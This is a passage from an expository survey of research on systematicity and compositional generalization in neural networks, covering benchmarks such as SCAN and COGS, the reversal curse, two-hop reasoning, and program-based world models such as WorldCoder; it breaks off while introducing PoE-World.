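### The systematicity argument

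Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

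A neural network need not have such parts. It might have one unit for "John as lover" and an unrelated one for "John as loved", so being able to represent John loving someone would not by itself enable it to represent someone loving John.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network cannot explain systematicity if its representations lack recombinable parts. If the representations have such parts and the network processes them according to their arrangement, then the network is only one way of building a symbol-processing machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, but thought these would tell psychologists nothing new about how the mind works.

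Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many researchers were already building networks with structured representations, as Smolensky did with tensor products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument they were answering would rule out systematicity in every neural network, including the brain.

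Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that researchers can train a network to be systematic, but can also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". On this argument, systematicity in a network would be a lucky accident. Others pointed out that a programmer can write a symbolic program with the same gap. This reply seems right, and it means that systematicity has to be judged system by system. It depends on a program's rules or on what a network has learned, and researchers can test what a network has learned.

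These tests can be more or less demanding. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished networks that handle new sequences of words from those that handle a word in a new grammatical role, such as "Mary" in "Mary loves John" when "Mary" was never a subject in training. A stricter standard also requires the network to get the meaning right.

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example:

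jump around right → RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

The thirteen words and six actions allow 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs and withheld different commands from training in each experiment.

| Commands kept out of training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
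| Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

Ordinary test sets resemble the random split in the first row, which leaves commands similar to each test command in the training data, so a network can do well by mixing and matching familiar stretches. In the other experiments, Lake and Baroni knew exactly which combinations were missing from the training data, because they had generated every command from a grammar. They also knew that the training data included examples of every rule needed to interpret the missing combinations.

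The gap between "turn left" and "jump" arises because, in training, the action LTURN appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump" by itself. The network represented "run" much like "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" did not resemble that of any other command.

Lake and Baroni recognized that the network might have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data. With eight of these combinations in training, accuracy on the others reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A learner that had worked out what "twice" does to any verb should not need so many examples. The correct answers were also inconsistent, as one network interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not the shorter "jump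 right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) described a follow-up by SCAN's designers in which networks had to form "jump around right" from words they had already seen in other combinations. The networks behaved considerably more systematically on this test, but the designers still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

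### COGS and new sentence structures

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a wider range of sentences, which a network translates into logical formulas:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

Here x₁ is the cat, x₂ is the act of smiling, and the formula represents the cat as the one who smiles. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. Some gaps concern individual words, such as "hedgehog", which appears as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Others concern structure. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but appear as subjects in the test.

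Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but 16–35% on sentences that combined known parts in ways left out of training. They scored zero or close to it when the sentence structure itself was new. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving 100 training examples of each new word instead of one did help, but only on sentences that tested new uses of words.

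Later work suggests that tests of new uses of words and tests of new structures measure very different things. Most nouns appear unchanged in the formula, and *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) found that a standard network with a copying mechanism could pass most of the tests that put nouns in new roles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word tests as filling fixed templates. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), models in an earlier study scored near 90% on new uses of words and near 0% on new structures.

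The notation may cause part of that failure. With a simpler output format, the same kind of model reached 10% on new structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores. A network could therefore correctly identify who did what to whom and still lose points for how it writes the answer.

### Training a network to recombine

People who hear a new verb have had years of practice using new verbs. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a small transformer similar practice by training it on 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated rules for translating words into symbols. In each problem, the network received some worked examples and had to translate new instructions. This is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn from the examples.

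They then compared the network with 25 people on an invented language that was not in its training. In one version, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one, "fep" repeats the preceding circle three times, and "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it:

dax fep → red red red

dax kiki lug → blue red

After studying 14 examples, people answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The network scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. The researchers had included typical human mistakes in the training data at about the rate people make them, which makes the similarity of the scores less impressive. A better measure of the network's ability is its accuracy when it always gave its most probable answer, which was 100% in its best training run.

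Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN and COGS, this time repeatedly changing what the words meant during training so that the network had to work out the current meanings from examples.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 93.92% | 99.13% |

However, the meta-learning network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method helps a network answer new questions when the problem resembles the practice problems, but not when the problem is of a different kind.

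Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, object that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) goes further, arguing that neural networks without built-in symbolic constraints neither behave systematically nor explain why minds do. The first claim fits the failures on new structures but is hard to reconcile with the scores above 99% on new uses of words. The second repeats Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a guarantee, which symbolic programs don't meet either.

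### Whether scale is enough

Developers of large models mostly rely on more data and bigger networks rather than on special training such as meta-learning. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether this is enough for networks to handle new combinations of known parts. They built families of artificial tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a fixed set. In the main family, a module is a grid of numbers, and adding several grids produces a small network whose outputs the trained network must predict. Choosing 3 modules from 16 gives 560 combinations, while choosing 6 from 32 gives 906,192.

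Networks with no special structure did better on combinations kept out of training when they had more neurons and trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. When each task combined up to 3 of 16 modules, large enough networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 on new combinations, whether they received a sentence naming the modules or only examples of the task.

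Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination separately would take exponentially more neurons. This may explain why larger networks didn't simply memorise, but the proof doesn't show that training will find the compact solution.

The results depend on what the training data cover. Every module has to appear, and the modules must not split into groups that never appear together. If two groups of eight modules each occurred only among themselves, different rules for combining modules across the groups would fit the training data equally well, so no learner could tell which rule was right. Rarely seen modules also lowered scores, but unusually common ones did not.

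SCAN's "jump" experiment does not meet the second condition, because "jump" appears only by itself in the training data. The score of 1.2% may therefore be due as much to a lack of evidence about how "jump" combines with other words as to an inability to recombine known parts. People can use "jump" in new commands because they already know how verbs behave.

Redhardt and colleagues first titled their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, then changed "leads" to "can lead", which is more accurate. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that the diversity of the data matters in vision models too, and that more data alone does not produce compositional generalization. Likewise, the Manhattan networks trained on random walks formed a much better map than those trained on a larger number of tokens from shortest paths.

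In networks that handled new combinations, a linear probe could read from the activations which modules a task used. Networks that failed had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input included it explicitly. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar link in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melon eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the types of prompt whose parts a probe could read. These findings are correlations, since the researchers did not edit the activations.

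The coverage conditions are difficult to apply to language models because nobody has a list of the modules behind ordinary text. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that coverage alone is not always sufficient, and notes that most of this research does not directly address post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that even leading language models failed at compositional generalization, and investigates whether rewarding whole answers instead of individual tokens helps. That finding concerns earlier models, so it is weak evidence about today's strongest ones.

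### When the combination is already in the training data

COGS results are harder to interpret for large models than for small networks. The benchmark tests whether a network can use "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. But web text contains many sentences in which someone sees, feeds or picks up a hedgehog, so a correct answer from a model trained on that text doesn't show that it can recombine known parts.

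One precaution is to replace the test words with invented ones that the model cannot have read. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that this sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models, confirming an earlier result by Kim and colleagues. Networks without pretraining did about as well as before, so the new words did not make the task itself harder. However, some of the drop may have occurred because pretrained models have detailed representations of ordinary words but none of invented ones. This mismatch could cause errors even in a model that recombines familiar words well.

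Invented words don't always lower scores. Drożdż and Heilbron's language models could still track objects from place to place when the stories gave the objects made-up names. But a new word can appear in a very familiar pattern. A model trained on "walk twice", "knock twice" and thousands of similar phrases has little new to infer when it processes "dax twice".

Changing the rules is therefore a stronger precaution. Lake and Baroni randomly assigned the meanings in their invented language for each person, so no one could have known beforehand that "fep" meant "repeat three times". The ARC-AGI puzzles also require solvers to work out unfamiliar rules. Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments with GPT-4 in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for it, or at least an open question, but much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

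### Recombining symbols without knowing what they refer to

A network that passes a test whose words and rules are both new to it must be using parts that keep their role in new combinations, but those parts may still be only symbols. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that someone who learns that "dax" is a verb can use it in all kinds of sentences "without even knowing what the word means". The copying network did something similar when it moved nouns from COGS sentences into the right places in formulas.

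SCAN has the same limit. An agent carrying out "jump around right" makes four quarter turns and ends up facing the way it started. A network can produce the correct actions for all 20,910 commands without representing which way the agent faces, because the correct actions never depend on it.

In the example of the boxes, a system might translate "carry box 4 to the study" into MOVE(box 4, study), and do the same for every other box and room, including pairs that were not in its training data. Its commands would be fully compositional, but it might still give the key's location as the kitchen after someone carried box 4 to the study with the key inside. A test that scored only the translations would not detect this mistake.

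## Tests of drawing out what learned facts imply

Facts that a model learns from text imply other facts, just as moving a box implies that its contents have moved. A database that records that the key is in box 4 can answer both "Where is the key?" and "What is in box 4?" from that one entry. Language models often learn a fact in a form that lets them answer only one of these questions.

### The same fact from the other end

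Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people. For 30 facts, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by a film title. For another 30, the description came first. The training data included 30 rewordings of each fact, along with a separate set of facts stated in both orders so the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

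| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when the question supplied the description, so it had not learned the reverse even weakly.

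Tests with real facts showed a similar gap. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such privacy training, showed the same problem.

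When the prompt contains the statement, models can reverse it easily. They evidently understand that the reverse follows, but training on the statement doesn't store it in a form they can use from the other end. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, which trace the failure to word order in the training data and not to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. (Some statements have no valid reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names can produce a claim that doesn't follow. Berglund and colleagues avoided this by using descriptions that each fit one person.)

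Changes to training can raise the scores. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on reversed text, with names kept intact, in addition to ordinary text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50%.

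A model can score higher on reversed questions without storing one fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in missing words. This raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from near zero to 86% in one model and 45% in another. But when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell back to zero. The activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link. In the boxes example, such a model would need to change both entries whenever the key moved.

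### Chaining two facts

The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires one fact about Russ and another about the spouse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts of this kind. The models learned 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birthplace. For 450, training also included the two-step question and its answer. For the other 243, the models could usually answer the two-step question if they first wrote the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they had learned both facts.

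Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created Scala. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%. The model could correctly state the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it connected the two facts in only a minority of the cases where it could have.

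Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small networks trained from scratch. A transformer processes text in layers, from lower to upper. To answer the question about Russ, the lower layers must find the spouse and the upper layers must then look up the spouse's birthplace. But when a network learns a birthplace as a single fact, its lower layers find the city and its upper layers only turn it into an output, so the upper layers are never trained to look up that fact. The networks could therefore answer a new two-step question only if its second fact had already been the second step in a training example. Using the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second pass could use everything the layers had learned for the first.

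Larger networks trained on ordinary text also take a long time to acquire this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models scored close to chance on two-step questions about birth years, even with the facts in the prompt. Only the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that small models need exponentially more training data as the number of steps increases.

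Released models have nevertheless improved a great deal. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests them with questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models must answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, that model manages roughly four or five steps, even when some facts are fairly obscure. The failures of 2023 and 2024 were therefore not permanent limits on language models, though these scores don't show what changed.

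### Piecing together a hidden city

Models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed the location. After training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about which country it was in and what people ate there, although the training data included no such questions.

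In other experiments, models trained on single coin tosses could determine whether a coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them and calculate its inverse. But the results were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them.

Here, training worked better than prompting, the opposite of what happened with reversed facts. GPT-3.5 did worse when the prompt contained up to 200 of the examples than when it had trained on thousands of them. (Treutlein and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompts or let the model reason in writing.)

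A plausible reason for the difference is that the model's predictions of thousands of distances all depend on how it represents one name. Making "City 50337" resemble the model's existing representation of Paris improves all of those predictions and lets the model apply what it knows about Paris to City 50337. Learning to say "director" after "Daphne Barrington" doesn't help in the same way with a question that starts with the film. Whether a model picks up a consequence may therefore depend on whether representing it improves the predictions the model is trained to make.

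### One seen step and one rule

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this idea by changing what networks had to predict from while keeping the facts the same. Their simplest example has four states arranged in a circle. Moving left lowers the number of the state by one, moving right raises it by one, and 0 and 3 are neighbours. Suppose that one step is missing from the training data:

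| Starting state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads to | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right leads to | 1 | ? | 3 | 0 |

Moving left from 2 leads to 1. If moving right always undoes moving left, then moving right from 1, a step the network hasn't seen, must lead back to 2. The network is never given this rule, but it can learn it from the other states, where it sees moves in both directions.

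The main experiments used 1,024 states. Each left move led to a randomly chosen state, so the numbers gave no hints, and the researchers withheld 10% of one action's steps. They trained networks on paths made only of the remaining steps, such as starting at 2, going left to 1 and left again to 0. There were two ways of presenting such a path:

| Training | Input for the first prediction | Input for the second prediction |
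|---|---|---|
| Intermediate state shown | 2, left | 2, left, 1, left |
| Intermediate state hidden | 2, left | 2, left, left |

The correct answers are 1 and then 0 in both versions. If the network is shown the intermediate state, it can ignore the start of the path and look up where left leads from 1. If it isn't shown that state, it has to work it out and use it as the starting point for the next step. Both groups of networks took the same test, which covered only single steps, such as where right leads from 1.

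### Why hiding the intermediate state helps

A simple linear model shows how this difference could matter. Let each state s be a list of numbers x_s, and let each action a be a matrix M_a that turns one list into another. A final matrix U turns the result into a prediction, so the prediction for a single step is U M_a x_s.

With the intermediate state hidden, training pushes U M_L M_L x₂ towards the answer 0. Training on the single step from 1 pushes U M_L x₁ towards the same answer. An easy way to satisfy both is to make

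M_L x₂ = x₁

The result of moving left from 2 is then the same list of numbers that the model uses when it starts from 1. Detkov and Thomson call this a shared state representation. If it holds for every step in training, then each visible trip left and back again gives

M_R M_L x_u = x_u

for its starting state u. With enough such states, this can be true only if M_R M_L leaves every list unchanged. The missing step follows:

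M_R x₁ = M_R M_L x₂ = x₂

For example, the four states could be the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with right as a quarter-turn anticlockwise and left as a quarter-turn clockwise. Turning (0, 1) anticlockwise gives (−1, 0), which is state 2.

When the intermediate state is shown, training constrains only U M_a x_s. We can replace every M_a by G M_a and U by U G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, without changing any prediction. If G is a quarter-turn, the model still gets each step right, so training doesn't penalise the change, but applying left and then right internally takes state 0 to state 2.

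The argument shows that hiding the state encourages a shared representation, but not that it guarantees one. Detkov and Thomson trained such linear models with the intermediate states either hidden or shown. When the states were hidden, the result of a step pointed in nearly the same direction as the list for the state it leads to (a cosine of 0.89, where 1 means identical directions). When the states were shown, the cosine was 0.00.

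### Which rules the networks learned

The researchers trained four kinds of network, including transformers and recurrent networks, and averaged their accuracy on the withheld steps.

| Rule | States shown | States hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right undoes left | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Two actions give the same result in either order | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| One action equals two others in a row | 0.1% | 88.8% |
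| Repeating an action four times leads back to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Two actions are identical | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Networks averaged 96% on the first three rules when the intermediate states were hidden and under 1% when they were shown, although both groups learned the steps in the training data. The transformers with hidden states knew all the training steps for the left-and-right rule after about 1,200 updates but needed about 16,000 to get half of the withheld steps right. Making the networks larger or training them for longer didn't help when the states were shown.

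The networks failed on the periodic rule even when the paths were long enough to contain the whole cycle. Suppose that right is the only action in the four-state world and the step from 3 to 0 is missing. State 3 then never appears as a starting point and state 0 never appears as an answer, so training doesn't teach the network how to use either in that role. A second action supplies these examples, but if it jumps between states at random, a shared representation becomes too complicated for the network to fit. Transformers got 99% of the withheld steps right when the second action did nothing, and 96% when it gave the same result whether it came before or after the periodic one. The failure therefore came from how the actions connected the states, and the networks could learn periodic rules in a more orderly world.

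These experiments show that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same facts, can learn either separate steps or a structure from which new steps follow. A network's failure to draw a consequence is therefore weak evidence that its architecture can't represent the rule. The amount of context similarly affected whether networks represented orbits as ellipses or forces.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a related effect with questions that require combining two learned facts. They designed networks that pass the intermediate answer through the same layers a second time. One version answered 99% of new two-step questions correctly when training scored only the final answer. When training scored every token, as it does for language models, that version's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined as training continued.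 The network retained both facts but became worse at combining them.

### From rooms to family trees

Detkov and Thomson also trained networks on views from a simulated room, where stepping left undoes stepping right. The networks correctly predicted 83% of the withheld left and right steps when the intermediate views were hidden and 50% when they were shown. But shifting the current picture sideways and finding the closest match gave 41%, so visual similarity may explain much of the 50%. When numbers replaced the pictures, the networks scored 94% with the intermediate views hidden and 0% with them shown. In scans of real homes, larger networks scored 66% and 13%, respectively.

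The networks could also use the steps they had inferred. In tests where every shortest route included a withheld step, planning with the networks trained on hidden states found a shortest route 78% of the time on average, compared with 13% for the other networks.

To test language models, the researchers took family relations from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed the people. One version of the training text contained sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other contained sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included each fact on its own. The researchers then tested the models on relations that the text had not stated in those words, such as Dana's grandparent. Four models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters averaged 73% on grandparents when the text omitted the intermediate person and about 1% when it named them. On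 successors and predecessors, they averaged 45% when the text omitted the intermediate person and about 1% when it did not.

Neither version taught the models to get from "Dana's parent is Bram" to "Bram's child is Dana", so GPT-4's problem with Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son remained. Detkov and Thomson attribute the failure to siblings. If Bram has several children, going from Dana to her parent and then to a child may lead to her brother, so "child" doesn't reliably undo "parent". They tested this on artificial family trees with small transformers. Accuracy was 99% when every parent had one child, 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second, and at most 3% when that chance was 75% or more. Siblings wouldn't confuse a person, who would understand that a parent's children *include* the person we started from. The networks seem to have learned something closer to an equation in which "child"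 undoes "parent", which fails when a relation has several answers.

In a larger test, Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters learned about up to 4,086 people from Wikipedia-style articles. They correctly answered 81% of questions about unstated grandparents when the articles omitted the intermediate person, and almost none when the articles named that person. The models were fine-tuned, and each was trained once per condition, so it isn't known whether omitting the intermediate person would also help during the original training of a much larger model.

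The 81% also overstates how much the models inferred. The articles that omitted the intermediate person still said that someone's "mother's father was Andrew Ling", and the test asked for that person's maternal grandfather. A model could answer by learning that the two phrases mean the same thing, without combining two facts. Detkov and Thomson checked for this shortcut in their artificial worlds by removing the corresponding paths from training. Accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, while the networks that saw intermediate states stayed at zero. The shortcut therefore explains some but not all of the success there.

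Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested models on questions about people for whom no such shortcut existed. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and added two-step sentences about some of them. Sentences that left out the intermediate person raised accuracy on two-step questions about these people, to as much as 76% when combined with sentences that named the intermediate person, which had almost no effect alone. For people who appeared in no two-step sentences, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% in every condition. The networks in Detkov and Thomson's test without shortcuts had some success, perhaps because the states in the withheld steps still appeared in other two-step paths.

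### Consequences that depend on other consequences

Some missing steps follow from the training data only after a network has inferred another missing step. Detkov and Thomson define a step's proof depth as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive it. Suppose that moving forward and moving right give the same result in either order, and that a network has seen these steps:

1 → forward → 0

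0 → right → 2

1 → right → 3

Going forward and then right from 1 leads to 2. Going right and then forward must lead there too, and right from 1 leads to 3, so forward from 3 leads to 2. This step has depth one. If training never showed this step and another step can't be worked out without it, that other step has depth two.

Transformers trained on two-step paths with hidden states got 95% of the depth-one steps right, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. If two independent inferences each succeed 95% of the time, both succeed about 90% of the time, so the drop to 49% is much larger than accumulated errors would produce. In the idealised linear model, depth wouldn't matter, because the two actions would lead to the same result in either order from any state. The trained networks seem to have learned the rule only approximately, or to apply it reliably only near the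 steps they have seen.

Training on longer paths improved accuracy. Training on three-step paths raised accuracy at depth two by 43 percentage points. Networks trained on four-step paths got roughly 20% of the deepest steps right, at depths where networks trained on two-step paths were guessing.

The order of learning suggests that the networks build on their own earlier inferences. With four-step paths, they reached half their final accuracy at depth one after 26,000 updates, at depth two after 50,000, at depth three after 102,000 and at depth four after 236,000. The same order could appear if deeper steps just take longer to learn, so the researchers also checked whether the networks had already learned the particular steps from which each correct answer followed. They had not for only 3% of correct answers, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled steps of the same depth.

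## Systems built with explicit objects, rules or programs

Networks that learn a rule only approximately make more mistakes when one inference depends on another. A computer running a written rule applies it the same way every time, however long the chain of inferences. Some researchers therefore give an AI system a separate world model with readable parts instead of relying on training to produce one inside a network. In the most explicit designs, a program contains all the rules of a small world. Other designs specify only that a scene consists of objects, or only that one network should predict what happens next, and leave the rest to training.

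### Sentences translated into a probabilistic program

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) separates language from reasoning. A language model translates sentences into code, and the reasoning happens in a probabilistic program, which describes the ways a situation could have come about and how likely each one is.

Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. A handwritten program gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which determines how often the player slacks off. The researchers showed this program and a few sample translations to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex then translated statements such as "Josh won against Lio" into conditions the tournament must meet, and questions into quantities to calculate. To answer a question, the software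 generates random tournaments, discards those that break a condition and calculates the answer from the rest. Given that Josh had beaten Lio, Alex, and then Lio and Alex as a team, it calculated that a newcomer called Gabe had a 23.9% chance of beating Josh.

Suppose Gabe then wins. How much this reveals about Gabe's strength depends on Josh's laziness. With made-up numbers, say that Gabe is equally likely to be strong or weak. When Josh tries, a strong Gabe wins 60% of the time and a weak Gabe 10%. When Josh slacks off, either wins 90% of the time. If Josh slacks off in one match out of ten, the chance of a win is 0.63 for a strong Gabe and 0.18 for a weak one, so the probability that Gabe is strong rises from 50% to

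0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) ≈ 78%

If Josh slacks off in eight matches out of ten, it rises only to 53%. Wins over lazy opponents count for less because of how strength and laziness combine, so nobody has to write a separate rule to discount them.

Wong and colleagues use such examples to illustrate a proposal. The translations keep only the information that the program can represent. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that the pair cooperated well, but the program has no variable for teamwork, so the translation leaves this out. It would also leave out any mention of an injury.

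Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, try to remove this limit by having a language model write a new program for each situation. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates the observations and questions, then lists background knowledge that might matter and how the variables depend on one another, and then writes the program. For example, when a commentator mentioned that a player had just had an energy drink, one program multiplied that player's pulling strength by 1.3.

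The researchers compared the programs' answers with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. In the hardest of three experiments, where other participants had added comments about things like injuries and drugs, the programs matched people's judgments substantially better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in writing. The language model tended to overreact to surprises, sometimes reversing its view of two racers after one unexpected result. In the biathlon, however, the two approaches did about equally well.

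The programs mostly rearranged pieces from the examples in the prompt. The system couldn't handle comments such as one about a player who was fast before an ankle injury in the fourth match, until the researchers added an example that put events in order. It could therefore recombine existing parts but had trouble inventing new ones. The experiments also measured agreement with people rather than correctness.

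### Rules written and repaired as code

Codex translated sentences about a world whose rules someone had already written, but in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had a language model work out the rules from experience. WorldCoder receives a scene as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and sometimes other properties, such as whether a door is locked. It stores two Python functions, one that returns the next state for any state and action, and one that returns the reward for a given goal.

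GPT-4 writes both functions after seeing some of the recorded steps. If the program gets any recorded step wrong, GPT-4 sees the failures and revises it. Each revision is a new program that may itself need revising, so the system must decide which one to work on. It gives each program a score that starts at

(1 + 5h) / 7

where h is the share of the recorded steps that the program gets right. A program that is right 60% of the time starts at 0.571, and one that is right half the time starts at 0.5. After one failed attempt to repair the better program, its score also falls to 0.5. (The system draws random values around these scores, so it sometimes tries the weaker program anyway.)

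The program must also make the goal reachable. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward, the program might include a rule that touching the key earns one. The rule may be false, but acting on it gets the agent to the key.

A small example shows what a written rule adds. Suppose a player who steps onto ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends:

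```
def move(cell, step, floor):
    while floor[cell + step] != "wall":
        cell = cell + step
        if floor[cell] != "ice":
            break
    return cell
```

Suppose the squares of a corridor, numbered from 0, are wall, ground, ice, ice, ice, ground, wall. A player who moves right from square 1 slides across the ice and stops on square 5. If the description of the floor is changed to wall, ground, ice, ice, wall, the same function gives square 3, where the wall stops the slide. A system that had stored "right from square 1 leads to square 5" would have to learn the second corridor from scratch.

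WorldCoder built a working model of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, from its first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban, but GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. Using GPT-4 to write the model as a program cost about $15, and the agent could then act without calling GPT-4 again.

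Separating the two functions also helped WorldCoder adapt to new goals. After learning how keys and doors work, it could follow a new instruction to open a door by changing only the reward function. The system works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the agent sees the whole state as a list of objects. It also failed on levels with five or more boxes, because searching for a plan became too difficult even with the right rules.

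### Hundreds of small programs

A single program becomes hard to write and repair as a world gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of short programs instead, each covering one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The system multiplies their predictions:

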